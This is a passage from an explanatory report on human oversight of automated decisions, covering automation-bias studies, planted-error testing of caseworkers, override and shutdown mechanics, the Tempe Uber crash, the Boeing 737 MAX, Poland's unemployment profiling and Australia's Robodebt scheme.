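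The radiologists' *c* was 28 per cent and their *f* was 22 per cent, a ratio of 1.3 when they needed 2.7. They were wrong in 70 per cent of the cases where they disagreed with the AI, even though frequent disagreement can look like independent judgement.

*Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* compared how nine readers assessed 20 brain scans with and without AI. On scans where the AI reported a false finding, inexperienced readers rated 19 of 30 readings as unremarkable when working alone, but only 7 of 30 after seeing the false finding. The number fell from 18 to 14 for moderately experienced readers and stayed at 19 for very experienced readers. Three readers per group are too few to establish that experts are immune to automation bias, which did affect the experts in the mammography study.

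### Recruiters and lenders

The European Commission's Joint Research Centre ran a much larger experiment, which Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues (2024) describe in *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*. They recruited 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany. Each professional chose one applicant from each of 12 pairs to hire or lend to. The applicants were 528 real people who had earlier completed a timed addition task and played a game in which they decided how much borrowed money to return. The professionals earned more if they chose someone who had done well.

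About a third of the professionals worked alone. Another third received ratings from a "generic" system that used gender and nationality, and the rest received ratings from a "fair" system that left both out. The researchers told people with the generic system that relying on it might lead them to discriminate, and their screens showed how each applicant's gender and nationality affected the rating.

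People followed the generic system as much as the fair one, so the warning made no detectable difference. People working alone had favoured women. The fair system removed that preference, and the generic system led to discrimination against women and Italian applicants despite human oversight.

Yet these professionals often went against the system's ratings. Even when it rated one applicant two grades above the other, they chose the better-rated one only about 55 per cent of the time. Following either system completely would have earned most of them significantly more. Gaudeul and colleagues therefore conclude that the professionals showed algorithm aversion, a tendency to reject a system's advice, rather than automation bias.

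The two findings are consistent if the professionals had low sensitivity, meaning they rejected much of the advice but were not particularly likely to reject the advice they should have. This raises doubts about the EU AI Act's rule on awareness of automation bias. The experiment's warning concerned discrimination, so the experiment doesn't directly test that rule, but the warning was more specific than a general notice that outputs may be wrong.

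The task was artificial, since few employers choose between strangers using only six facts about them. In interviews, 13 of the participants asked for better guidance on when to override the system. They also complained that they got no feedback on whether their decisions or the system's had been right. EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025) recommends giving decision-makers data on their own performance and possible biases.

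### Judges who override risk scores

American judges often see a score that estimates whether a defendant will miss a court date or commit another crime, and they can depart from it. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2022) cites research on when they do. In Kentucky, judges deciding on bail departed from lenient recommendations more often for Black defendants than for white defendants with similar moderate scores. In Virginia, judges tended to sentence young defendants leniently even when the score rated them high-risk.

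The pattern in Kentucky is hard to defend as error correction, but the Virginia judges may have understood the score and considered youth a reason for mercy. That is a mistake only if the sole aim is to predict reoffending. An override can therefore be defensible even if it makes predictions less accurate, and one that makes them more accurate can be indefensible. So an office has to define an error before it can count errors.

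Individual judges also differ a great deal. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) studied bail decisions and estimated that about 90 per cent of judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and most of those did no better than chance. The other 10 per cent did better than the algorithm, which an average over all the judges would hide. A court that knew which judges these were could give them more discretion and learn what they noticed.

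### Doctors and language models

*Augmentation or erosion?* describes it as plausible that a language model's fluent prose makes automation bias more likely, but reports finding no study that tested this directly. A 2025 trial in Pakistan provides evidence that doctors follow a language model's mistakes. Qazi and colleagues gave 44 doctors six written cases to diagnose with advice from ChatGPT. The half who received accurate advice throughout scored about 85 per cent, while the half who received advice with deliberate errors in three of the cases scored about 73 per cent.

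All the doctors had completed an AI course that covered how to evaluate a model's answers critically. The trial doesn't show how much worse they would have done without the course, but this training didn't make them safe overseers.

A wrong answer alone doesn't establish automation bias, since the doctor might have made the same mistake without help. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, a simulation with trainee doctors who read breast images, counted a response as automation bias only if it matched the model's wrong suggestion. This excludes wrong answers that differed from the suggestion, but some trainees would have picked the same wrong category unaided. The best design compares answers on the same cases with and without the suggestion, as the aneurysm study did.

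### When people improve on the system

Studies of people working with AI compare the combination with either the person alone or the AI system alone. The first comparison is useful to a hospital considering whether to buy an AI system to support its doctors. The second is more relevant to oversight because it shows what the person adds.

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. On average, people with AI did better than people alone, but about 0.23 standard deviations worse than the person or the AI alone, whichever was better.

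Results varied widely around the average, depending on the task. People and AI together did worse than the better of the two alone on decisions, but did better on creating content. They also did better where people alone outperformed the AI. In one bird identification task, people alone were right 81 per cent of the time, the AI alone 73 per cent and the two together 90 per cent. In a task on spotting fake hotel reviews, the figures were 55 per cent for people, 73 per cent for the AI and 69 per cent for both. The people identifying birds knew enough to tell when the AI was wrong, but those judging reviews could barely recognise a fake and so had no basis for correcting the AI.

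*Humanwashing* (Wilson, Swana and colleagues, 2026) infers from this pattern that better models may lead to poorer outcomes. That goes further than the evidence, which compares the person and AI together with whichever performs better alone. If the AI's accuracy rises from 73 to 90 per cent and their combined accuracy rises from 69 to 85, the person's involvement lowers accuracy by five points instead of four, but applicants still get more correct decisions than before.

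Medical research looks more favourable. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare* reviewed 140 studies published up to October 2025. Most reported benefits from combining people and AI, usually on short-term measures rather than patient outcomes. *Large Language Models in Clinical Trial Recruitment* cites a meta-analysis of 52 healthcare studies in which AI generally improved clinicians' performance, but the combination outperformed both the clinician alone and the AI alone less often than expected. This is consistent with Vaccaro and colleagues' results, since a doctor who does better with AI may still not do better than the AI alone.

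There is also some evidence from real administration. In Michigan, human review seems to have reduced false fraud findings. When a system is wrong 93 per cent of the time, almost any override is likely to be an improvement. A caseworker with modest skill can do a lot of good by overseeing a bad system, but replacing the system would usually do more good.

### What improves detection

**Deciding before seeing the output** gives the caseworker her own judgement to compare with the system's. The EDPS suggests it for non-urgent tasks and notes that some radiology departments encourage it. It helped in the apartment-price experiments. It also creates a record of how often she changes her mind after seeing a score.

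Answering before seeing the system's output takes longer, and a person who has committed to an answer may stick to it even when the system is right. The 52-study meta-analysis found better results when clinicians considered the AI's output alongside their own assessment than when either the clinician or the AI handed the case over to the other. That supports having both judgements available, but it doesn't settle which should come first.

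An office can also combine independent judgements without asking anyone to weigh advice. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) analyses an arrangement in which a person and an AI decide separately and a second person breaks the tie if they disagree. If both people are right with probability *h* and the system with probability *a*, and their mistakes are independent, the chance of a right decision is:

$$ha + h\left[h(1-a) + (1-h)a\right]$$

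In one arrangement, a caseworker and a system judge each case separately, and a second caseworker decides when they disagree. If each caseworker is right 90 per cent of the time and the system is right 95 per cent of the time, the final decision is right 98.1 per cent of the time, and only 14 per cent of cases need the second caseworker. If the caseworkers are right only 80 per cent of the time, the final decision is right 94.4 per cent of the time, slightly less often than the system alone. These figures assume that mistakes are independent, which they rarely are. If both caseworkers and the system misread irregular income, all three would wrongly refuse a roofer whose earnings vary.

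**Prompts that force a check** make people stop and think before they accept an output. The screen might withhold the score for 20 seconds, show it only on request or require the caseworker to enter the applicant's yearly income before she can sign. In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos tested designs like these and found that they reduced over-reliance more than simple explanations did. Participants rated the most effective designs lowest, and people who enjoy effortful thinking benefited most.

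An office should therefore expect complaints about a prompt that helps caseworkers catch wrong outputs. Asking the caseworker for the yearly income is probably better than imposing a 20-second delay, because she has to look at the evidence to answer the question but can wait out the delay without looking at it.

**Training on errors** means showing overseers real examples of wrong outputs, so they learn what the system's failures look like. The EDPS cites research in which direct exposure to failures during training reduced automation bias. The mammography experiment instead began with ten correct suggestions, much as a vendor's demonstration would.

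Feedback after the decision also seems to matter. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* reanalysed the 74 papers in Vaccaro and colleagues' meta-analysis. Relative to the better of the human or the AI alone, people working with AI tended to do better in studies that told participants whether they had been right than in studies that didn't. Explanations were associated with better results when participants also got feedback and with worse results when they didn't. The reanalysis compares different studies, so something other than feedback may explain the difference, and it calls for experiments that vary feedback directly.

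Many offices can't provide this feedback without extra work. If the caseworker confirms a wrong refusal and the roofer doesn't appeal, she doesn't find out that she made a mistake. The office could have a colleague reassess a random sample of refusals from scratch and send her the results.

### Green's case against relying on oversight

Of the 41 policies that Green reviewed, 20 restrict "solely" automated decisions, 14 stress that officials must keep their discretion and 7 require "meaningful" human input. He argues that they rest on the untested assumption that people can oversee algorithms. An office can satisfy a restriction on solely automated decisions by having an official sign each one. Officials who keep their discretion can override outputs as judges did in Kentucky. Policies that require meaningful input rely on aids such as explanations and training, which don't reliably help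 people find mistakes.

His second objection, which follows from this one, is that a policy of human review legitimises flawed systems without correcting them. An agency might hesitate to buy a system it knows is inaccurate or unfair. If the law treats human review as the safeguard, the agency can buy the system anyway, and when someone is harmed, the agency and the vendor can blame the official who signed. Wilson and colleagues take up this argument and call the practice "humanwashing", by analogy with greenwashing.

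Before the agency uses an algorithm, Green would require it to justify using one for this decision at all and to present evidence that people can oversee it in the way proposed. The public could then review the justification, and a democratic body would have to approve it. If tests showed that caseworkers couldn't detect the system's mistakes about self-employed people, the agency would have to fix the system or do without it, and adding another reviewer would not be enough.

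One reply is that the evidence is not uniform enough to support his argument. Some judges, experienced radiologists and people who know birds do improve on a system, and how an office arranges the work affects how many mistakes people find. But if skill varies so much between people and tasks, an agency can't assume that its own caseworkers have it, so this reply supports testing.

Caseworkers also make mistakes without the system, and on average people with AI do better than people alone. Suppose unaided caseworkers get 10 per cent of applications wrong and caseworkers with the system get 6 per cent wrong. An agency that waits two years for perfect proof that oversight works exposes applicants to the higher error rate in the meantime. Green could answer that the agency should then publish those two figures, because they would justify the system far better than the presence of a human would.

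Organisations also struggle to prove that an oversight arrangement works before they have used it. Langer and colleagues hold that organisations can achieve effective oversight only by repeatedly measuring and adjusting it. Laboratory tests also leave out the boredom and pressure of ordinary work. A trial run would reduce this difficulty. The office could let the system score real applications for three months while caseworkers decide without it. Other caseworkers could then test the proposed review on the same files before any score affects an applicant.

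Some of the roles that Crootof and colleagues list, such as treating the applicant as a person, don't depend on accuracy. They can be legitimate reasons to keep a human decision, but an agency that relies on these reasons shouldn't tell applicants that the caseworker protects them from the system's errors.

Johann Laux, whose proposal of "institutionalised distrust" the EDPS summarises, accepts much of Green's diagnosis. He would keep human oversight but assumes that overseers will be fallible or biased, so he proposes safeguards such as rotating the role, having several people decide and publishing the results of tests of human oversight. Laux and Ruschemeier also want technical standards under the EU AI Act to refer to current research on how people interact with AI.

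Green's argument is strongest against an agency that uses human review to justify tolerating a known fault. The proof he asks for can be simple, because an agency can calculate whether review helps if it can estimate *e*, *c* and *f* for its own system and staff. It has little basis for claiming that review helps if it has never tried to make this calculation.

### Tests with planted errors

To estimate *c*, an office needs outputs that it knows to be wrong, and it can plant these itself. It can't just use the system's real mistakes, because its records don't include the ones that everybody missed.

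Airports already do this with Threat Image Projection, which the EDPS describes as inserting fictional images of dangerous items into luggage X-rays at unpredictable moments. Screeners get immediate feedback on whether they noticed the item, so the tool both measures attention and helps to maintain it. Spain's AI agency would confine planted errors to test environments, but the airport example suggests that live use can be safe if nobody is at risk when the overseer misses one. A benefits office, for example, could insert invented applicants and have the software hold back any letters about them.

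Suppose a caseworker catches all of *n* planted errors. Her true miss rate may still be above zero, because she may have been lucky. If her miss rate is *m* and each file is independent, the chance that she catches all of them is (1 − *m*)ⁿ. The 95 per cent upper bound is the value of *m* at which this chance falls to 5 per cent:

$$(1-m)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad m = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

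The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3.

| Planted errors, all caught | Exact upper bound on the miss rate | 3/*n* |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 25.9% | 30% |
| 30 | 9.5% | 10% |
| 60 | 4.9% | 5% |
| 300 | 1.0% | 1% |

A caseworker who catches all ten planted errors could still be missing a quarter of all wrong outputs. To establish that she misses no more than 5 per cent, the office needs about 60 planted errors with no misses, or 93 with one miss. At 20 planted errors a month, reaching 60 takes three months. Pooling results from several caseworkers is faster, but the 5 per cent limit then applies to their average, which may hide one person who misses most wrong outputs.

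A test made up only of planted errors does not measure *f*, the share of right outputs that a caseworker wrongly overrides. A caseworker who overrides every output would get a perfect score. The office also needs to include files with outputs it knows are right, preferably some that look odd, such as a correct refusal of someone with irregular income. The formula determines how many it needs. If the system errs 5 per cent of the time and a caseworker catches 60 per cent of its mistakes, *f* has to stay below 3.2 per cent. To show that it does, she would have to review about 95 right outputs without overriding any. If the system errs only 1 per cent of the time, the number rises to about 500.

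The test can also overstate how well the caseworker normally catches errors. If the system errs 1 per cent of the time and the office adds 20 planted errors to her 1,000 files, the error rate in the files she sees rises to nearly 3 per cent, and people look harder when they find mistakes more often. Her catch rate may drop again when the test ends. Running the test permanently at a low rate avoids this and also gives her regular feedback.

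Most importantly, the planted errors have to resemble the system's real ones. A caseworker may catch 60 errors that are easy to plant, such as a wrong date of birth or a missing signature, without ever checking an applicant's monthly income. The office would do better to build its test from past mistakes found through appeals or reassessed samples, and to add new types as it discovers them.

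## How overriding, reversing and stopping work

Noticing that the roofer's score is wrong doesn't help him until somebody changes what happens next. The changes a caseworker can still make depend on how much has already been done with the score.

### From the score to its effect

Suppose the system gives the roofer a score of 22 at 9.12 on Monday. At first the score is only a proposal in the office's software. When the software releases the refusal, a letter goes out and the payment software closes his claim. Other offices may then act on the refusal, for instance by ending a discount on his local tax. People can intervene at four points in this process.

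| Point | What a person can do | What this needs |
|---|---|---|
| Before release | Override the output | A queue that keeps the output from taking effect, and a screen for entering a different decision |
| During a holding period | Override the output before time runs out | A timer, a list of what is due for release, and a rule for outputs nobody has looked at |
| After the effect | Reverse the output | A record of the earlier state, and a list of everyone and every system that received the output |
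| On the whole system | Stop it | A control that works even if the model has failed, and a fallback process with people to run it |

Before release, the system's proposal and the caseworker's decision need separate fields, and the payment software has to read the caseworker's decision. If they shared one field, her decision would erase the evidence of what the system proposed. The screen also needs more options than "accept" and "reject", because rejecting a proposed refusal doesn't by itself grant the benefit.

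A holding period lets the system run by itself but delays the effect of its decisions. Suppose the system refuses 50 people a day, the caseworker can read 40 refusals a day, and the office holds each letter for two working days before sending it automatically. Her backlog grows by ten a day. After eight days it reaches 80, which is two days' work, and from then on about ten letters a day go out unread. The office could instead hold every refusal until she has read it and send only approvals automatically. But the queue would keep growing, and the roofer can't pay his rent while his application is pending.

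Reversing takes more work because the refusal has already had effects elsewhere. The office has to reopen the claim as it stood on Monday, pay the arrears and tell the tax office to restore the discount. If the provider trains the next version on past decisions, someone also has to correct the roofer's record in the training data, or the system will learn to repeat the mistake. Some effects can't be undone. The EDPS gives the example of a system that identifies people for arrest and search. An officer may release a wrongly identified suspect, but the arrest has already happened.

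Stopping the system on Thursday prevents further scores but does not affect the letters sent since Monday. The office also has to decide what to do with the outputs still queued, which came from the same faulty system.

### Why stopping is not always safe

Neither Article 14 of the EU's AI Act nor AESIA's guide to that article defines the "safe state" in which a stopped system must halt. A reasonable working definition is a condition in which the system can remain without causing harm until a person or another process takes over.

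The safe condition for an insulin pump depends on the fault. AESIA gives the hypothetical example of a device that misreads a patient's blood because of a physical failure and so proposes the wrong dose. Switching the pump off would end the bad doses, but a patient who depends on it would get no insulin, which can become dangerous within hours. The safer response is usually to ignore the system's proposals, continue with a background dose that a doctor set in advance, and sound an alarm. If the patient's blood sugar is already too low, however, the pump should pause the insulin.

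To reach a safe state on a motorway, a car driven by software has to slow down, leave the traffic and stop with its hazard lights on. Switching the software off in the middle lane would be unsafe, because somebody or something must steer until the car has stopped. The car therefore needs a separate backup in case its main steering software fails.

A payment system that halts halfway through a transfer may have taken money from one account without adding it to another. To stop safely, it has to complete or cancel every transfer it has begun and queue the new ones. Even then, if the queue includes wages, it can be held safely for only a few hours. If a bank switches off only the fraud check, it can send payments unchecked, hold them all, or release small payments to familiar recipients and hold the rest, but it needs to choose before an emergency.

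Buscemi, Deckenbrunnen and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act*, translate the Act's requirements into checks that an assessor can carry out. Two of these concern what happens after a failure: whether redundant components can keep the service going, and whether the system can transfer control to a person. Redundant components help when a server breaks down but not in the roofer's case, because a second copy of the same model will also give him a 22.

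### The time condition

A person can prevent harm only if everything she has to do takes less time than the output needs to cause it:

$$t_{\text{notice}} + t_{\text{understand}} + t_{\text{decide}} + t_{\text{act}} < t_{\text{harm}}$$

All of these times are measured from when the output appears. She can override an output only if she finishes before it takes effect, and reversing it prevents harm only if she finishes before the effect does damage she can't undo.

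Suppose a bank's fraud system wrongly blocks a customer's account at noon, and she will lose a flat unless she pays the deposit by 3 p.m. The block takes effect immediately, so an analyst can't prevent it but has until the deadline to reverse it. There are 120 alerts ahead of hers, and three analysts clear 20 an hour each, so nobody opens her case for two hours. The analyst then needs ten minutes to understand it, two to decide and three to lift the block. The customer can use her account again at 2:15 p.m., in time to pay the deposit.

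If one analyst is ill, the wait alone takes three hours and the customer misses her deadline, even though nobody is working more slowly. A better explanation of the alert might save the analyst five minutes, which is too little to help here, but sorting alerts by customer deadline would help.

If the system makes the opposite mistake and lets a fraudulent instant payment through, the money can be gone in seconds, before any analyst can respond. The bank can extend *t*<sub>harm</sub> by holding first payments to new recipients for, say, four hours, although most of the people it delays will be honest.

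### The Tempe crash

On 18 March 2018, a test car belonging to Uber's self-driving division killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The software was driving, and an operator sat behind the wheel to take over in an emergency. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents in the United States, reconstructed the timeline of the last seconds before the crash in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

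| Seconds before impact | Event |
|---|---|
| 6 | The operator looks down towards her phone, which is streaming a video |
| 5.6 | The car's radar detects the pedestrian, and the system classifies her as a vehicle |
| 5.2 to 1.5 | The system keeps changing its classification between vehicle, bicycle and unknown object, and discards her earlier positions each time |
| 1.2 | The system recognises an emergency and suppresses braking for one second, without alerting the operator |
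| About 1 | The operator looks up |
| 0.2 | An alarm sounds |
| 0.02 | The operator starts to steer |

The car hit the pedestrian at 39 mph. The operator braked 0.7 seconds later.

An attentive driver could have met the time condition. The car came out of a curve 3.9 seconds before impact, about 74 metres from the crash site, at roughly 44 mph. With hard braking it needed about 21 metres to stop. That left 53 metres, or about 2.7 seconds, for the driver to notice the pedestrian, understand that she was crossing, decide to brake and press the pedal. The NTSB gives a stricter figure of 1.9 seconds, apparently because it subtracts the full 2.1 seconds the car takes to stop. A driver who took 0.7 seconds to notice, 0.4 to understand, 0.2 to decide and 0.3 to press the pedal would have braked after 1.6 seconds, soon enough on either figure.

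When the system recognised the emergency, the car was about 22 metres from the point of impact and needed about 21 metres to stop. If the alarm had sounded then, a second earlier than it did, a quick driver could have softened the impact but almost certainly not avoided it. The operator could have prevented the crash only if she had already been watching the road.

Uber suppressed braking because it worried that false alarms could make the car brake violently. It relied on the operator to deal with real emergencies, but gave her no signal when the system detected one. The software was also designed not to brake hard just to reduce the force of an unavoidable crash. Uber had disabled Volvo's own collision warning and automatic braking to avoid possible radar interference. Tests after the crash suggested that these systems might have prevented it or made it less severe.

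The NTSB named the operator's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause and Uber's inadequate safety procedures as contributing factors. Both findings seem right. The operator had time to act but was watching a video. Uber had made her attention the main protection in an emergency, although the NTSB notes that research consistently finds people very poor at monitoring automation for failures.

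### The Boeing 737 MAX

Boeing's 737 MAX had a function called MCAS, which moved the stabiliser on the aircraft's tail to push the nose down when a sensor indicated the nose was too high. MCAS followed fixed rules and did not learn from data, but like other overseers, the pilots had to notice a wrong output and deal with it. False sensor readings triggered MCAS on Lion Air flight 610 in October 2018 and Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 in March 2019. Both aircraft crashed, killing 346 people.

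According to the NTSB's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019), the pilots had one set of switches that could reverse the stabiliser's movement and another that could cut off its motor. But if they only reversed the movement and the false reading continued, MCAS would push the nose down again five seconds later. On the Lion Air flight, MCAS did this more than 20 times in six minutes. The crew countered each push, though not fully at the end, and never stopped MCAS.

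The Ethiopian crew did apparently cut off the motor. This stopped MCAS, but it left the stabiliser where MCAS had moved it and disabled the electric switches for moving it back. Judging by the flight data, the motor was back on about half a minute before impact. The crew made two brief corrections, and five seconds later MCAS pushed the nose down again.

Stopping a system does not reverse what it has already done. On the 737 MAX, stopping the system also disabled the quickest way to reverse its effects. A benefits office could make a similar mistake if shutting down its scoring system also locked the screen where caseworkers correct old refusals.

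Boeing had assumed that pilots would respond immediately. Its simulator tests reproduced the stabiliser's movement but not the sensor failure behind it, so its test pilots did not face the accompanying airspeed and altitude warnings or the shaking control column. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure (2020) found that one of them still took more than ten seconds to diagnose the problem and respond, and called the condition "catastrophic". Federal guidelines assumed four seconds. The committee also found that Boeing had withheld the pilot's result from the regulator, and that most pilots did not know MCAS existed. The Jakarta Post's *Boeing jet design flaw led to Lion Air JT610 crash* (2019) reports that Indonesia's investigators listed design errors and missing information on handling failures among the causes of the Lion Air crash.

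The controls could work, since the crew on the same Lion Air aircraft's previous flight faced the same fault and landed safely after using the cutout switches. But according to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, a third pilot who happened to be riding in the cockpit recognised the problem and helped them.

Boeing later changed MCAS so that it activates only if both sensors agree, acts only once in response to a false reading, and never pushes harder than pilots can counter with the control column. The first two changes reduce the number of wrong outputs, and the third makes the rest easier to override.

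One of Buscemi and colleagues' checks is to confirm that a person can take manual control at any time, which they class as a process control rather than an empirical test. An assessor could therefore pass the 737 MAX because it had cutout switches and the Uber car because it had a brake pedal. A stronger check would measure how long ordinary operators take to respond to a realistic failure with all its warnings.

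### Handing over uncertain cases

Deferral means a system hands a case to a person instead of deciding it. It usually does this when its confidence falls below a threshold the provider or deployer has set. A higher threshold sends more of the wrong outputs to a person, but also more of the right ones.

Suppose the benefits system scores 1,000 applications and gets 70 wrong. The caseworker spends 12 minutes on each file, catches 60 per cent of the wrong outputs she sees and overrides 2 per cent of the right ones.

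| System hands over outputs below | Files for the caseworker | Hours of work | Wrong outputs nobody reviews | Wrong final decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No handover | 0 | 0 | 70 | 70 |
| 80% confidence | 80 | 16 | 44 | 55 |
| 90% confidence | 200 | 40 | 26 | 47 |
| 95% confidence | 400 | 80 | 12 | 42 |
| Every output | 1,000 | 200 | 0 | 47 |

With the threshold at 90 per cent, for example, 26 wrong outputs never reach her, she misses about 18 of the 44 that do, and she adds about three mistakes of her own.

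She sees 26 wrong outputs in the first 16 hours of work. Moving from a 95 per cent threshold to full review takes another 120 hours and shows her only 12 more. It also makes the decisions worse, because in those 600 files she corrects about seven mistakes and adds about 12. An office concerned only with accuracy would choose the 90 per cent threshold if it had 40 hours available, and should stop at 95 per cent even if it had unlimited time.

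The system is confident about the 12 remaining mistakes. If it has learned to treat irregular income as a sign of ineligibility, it may refuse the roofer and everyone like him with 97 per cent confidence. A threshold below 97 per cent will not send his file to the caseworker, even if the system is well calibrated overall.

The EDPS warns that systems often can't assess the limits of their own competence, and that even a system that detects high uncertainty may keep operating unless it has a mechanism for handing control to a human. In the Tempe crash, Uber's system kept reclassifying the pedestrian for about four seconds. Uber could have designed it to alert the operator when this happened, but would also have had to find out how often harmless objects produced the same pattern.

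An office can catch some of a system's confident mistakes with rules that flag cases for a person however confident the system is. The EDPS suggests that a welfare system should alert a person when income records conflict with what the applicant declared. The benefits office could add a rule for incomes that vary widely from month to month. These rules catch only problems that someone has anticipated, so the office should also review a random sample of confident outputs.

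The EDPS objects that sampling happens after decisions have taken effect. The office can avoid this for the sampled applicants by sampling letters it has not yet sent. Other applicants benefit only if the sample reveals a fault and the office acts on it.

### What an override log has to record

A record that the caseworker overrode the roofer's refusal at 10.46 on Tuesday doesn't establish that she did so in time, because the refusal letter may have gone out at 10.30. To show that the refusal could still be overridden, the log also needs to include the output's status when she acted and confirmation that her decision reached the systems that carry it out.

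| What to record | Example |
|---|---|
| Output, stated confidence and model version | 22, refuse; 97%; version 4.1 |
| When the system produced the output and when she opened the file | Monday 9.12; Tuesday 10.40 |
| What her screen displayed | Score, recommendation and twelve monthly incomes |
| State of the output when she acted, and when the hold was due to end | Held; Wednesday 9.12 |
| Her decision, time and reason | Grant; Tuesday 10.46; yearly income is within the limit |
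| Confirmation from other systems | Letter cancelled 10.47; payment set up 10.48 |

The software that releases the letters should record the state of the output, because the caseworker may not know whether a letter has gone. If she reverses an output, the log would also need to record the state she restored and the systems she notified. Buscemi and colleagues' checks include tamper-evident logs, in which any later change to an entry leaves a trace. The office should keep the same record when she accepts an output, because otherwise it can't show that she had a real chance to reject it.

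Contributors to a European Commission forum discussion, Phiri's *Human Oversight Is Not the Same as Human Approval* (2026), apply similar reasoning to a clinician who overrides a confident recommendation. Royce Priem points out that nobody can later reconstruct from paperwork what the clinician saw or whether intervention was still possible, because these exist only at that moment. Remy Wehrung expects AI-based monitoring to collect most of this evidence. Mototsugu Shiraki replies that such monitoring can't supply the clinician's reasons if nobody recorded them. These are individual opinions, but Priem's point is hard to dispute, so a provider has to build the log before the first case arrives.

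The next overseer may need the log more urgently than an auditor does. After the Lion Air aircraft landed safely on the evening before the crash, its captain entered the warnings in the maintenance log but did not mention the cutout switches. The crew of flight 610 therefore took off without knowing what had brought the aircraft under control.

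## Authority, time and incentives of overseers

The caseworker may accept the refusal even if she is fairly sure that the roofer's score is wrong and could still override it before the refusal letter goes out. The EDPS notes that people hold back because they fear the consequences if the system later turns out to be right, and because they feel unqualified to challenge a system that handles complex or specialised data.

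### What an override costs the caseworker

The risk to her depends on which mistake she makes. An auditor may find her name on the payment if she grants the benefit to someone who doesn't qualify, but the office finds out that she confirmed a wrong refusal only if the applicant appeals.

Suppose auditors discover one wrong grant in five, appeals expose one wrong refusal in twenty, and her manager reacts equally badly to both. If *p* is the probability she gives to the refusal being wrong, overriding is the safer choice for her only when:

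$$0.05\,p > 0.20\,(1-p)$$

So *p* must be above 80 per cent. If she is only 70 per cent sure that the roofer qualifies, she protects herself by refusing him. The office has raised her threshold for an override without changing anything on her screen.

Sometimes the people who could spot a problem have no authority to act on it. In 2020 the exams regulator Ofqual used an algorithm to standardise school grades, and about 40 per cent of students received lower grades than their teachers had predicted. Ofqual had set up an external advisory group, but the EDPS notes that it had no power to change how the algorithm was applied. When the Royal Statistical Society offered to help review the algorithm, Ofqual responded with non-disclosure agreements and limited engagement.

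### Poland's profiles for the unemployed

From May 2014, Polish labour offices had to use labour ministry software to sort unemployed people into three profiles. The Panoptykon Foundation, a Polish digital rights group, described the scheme in *Profiling the Unemployed in Poland* (2015). An adviser conducted a computer-based interview, and the software combined the answers with registration data such as age and education. It scored 24 items to estimate how far the person was from the labour market and how ready they were to enter it.

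The profile determined what help the office could offer. About a third of people ended up in Profile III, which gave access to few of the usual programmes. They couldn't see how the software scored their answers, and they had no proper way to appeal.

Advisers formally had the final decision on a person's profile, and they changed it in 0.58 per cent of cases. The system's true error rate is unknown, but if it had put just 5 per cent of people in the wrong profile, advisers would have corrected only about 12 per cent of those mistakes, even if every change was right.

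Accounts of the scheme say that advisers went along with the profiling result because they had too little time to consider it, feared repercussions from their supervisors, and believed the process was objective. Belief in the system is unlikely to be the main reason, because 44 per cent of labour offices said in a survey that profiling was useless in their daily work.

The 0.58 per cent also excludes any case in which an adviser got the profile she wanted by recording an answer differently. This workaround helps one person, but it makes the system look more accurate than it is and leaves the ministry no record of the disagreement to investigate.

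The scheme ended for other reasons. After a challenge by Poland's human rights commissioner, the Constitutional Tribunal ruled in June 2018 that the rules on profiling belonged in a statute, not a ministerial regulation. The government abandoned profiling in 2019.

### Robodebt

In Poland, an adviser remained involved but rarely intervened. Australia's Robodebt scheme removed the official from much of the process, as the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme described in its 2023 report.

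Before the scheme, Australia's welfare department checked people's reported income against tax records, and officers investigated about 20,000 discrepancies a year. Officers could ask an employer for payslips. This mattered because benefits depended on income in each fortnight, and the tax office usually had only a total for a longer period.

In July 2016 an online system took over most of this work. It sent people letters asking them to explain a discrepancy, sometimes involving jobs they had left years earlier. If they didn't respond, or only confirmed the total income, the system spread that income evenly over the period and calculated a debt. At the system's peak, the department started about 20,000 of these cases a week.

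Suppose a roofer earned $26,000 in the first half of the tax year, then had no work and claimed benefits in the second half. Averaging his income over the year's 26 fortnights makes it look as if he earned $1,000 a fortnight while telling the department he earned nothing. An officer with his payslips would have seen in minutes that he owed nothing.

In the early online version, many debt notices went out without an officer looking at the debt first. The Royal Commission considered the removal of the human element a key factor in the harm. The department had in effect moved the checking to welfare recipients, who had to find old payslips to disprove its calculation.

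People inside and outside the department objected. Government lawyers advised in 2014 that debts based on averaged income would be unlawful. Colleen Taylor, a compliance officer, warned senior managers in early 2017 that the scheme was wronging the people it was meant to serve. In March 2017 a tribunal member, Terry Carney, set aside a debt because averaging did not prove that it was owed. An appeal might have produced a public ruling against the whole scheme, but the department didn't appeal and went on averaging other people's income.

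The government stopped relying on averaging alone in November 2019. When a federal judge approved a settlement in 2021, he found that the government had unlawfully claimed at least A$1.76 billion from about 433,000 people.

Putting officers back into the process would have helped only if they had the time and authority to obtain payslips, as earlier officers did. An officer told to sign averaged debts would have produced the same unlawful debts. At one hour per case, 20,000 cases a week would have needed more than 500 full-time officers, and much of the scheme's expected saving came from not employing them. The Royal Commission recommended that the rules and algorithms behind automated decisions be open to independent scrutiny and that a body audit such decisions.

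### Three minutes a case

A reviewer who has eight hours to review 160 cases gets three minutes for each. If breaks, phone calls and a meeting take up an hour, she has a little over two and a half minutes.

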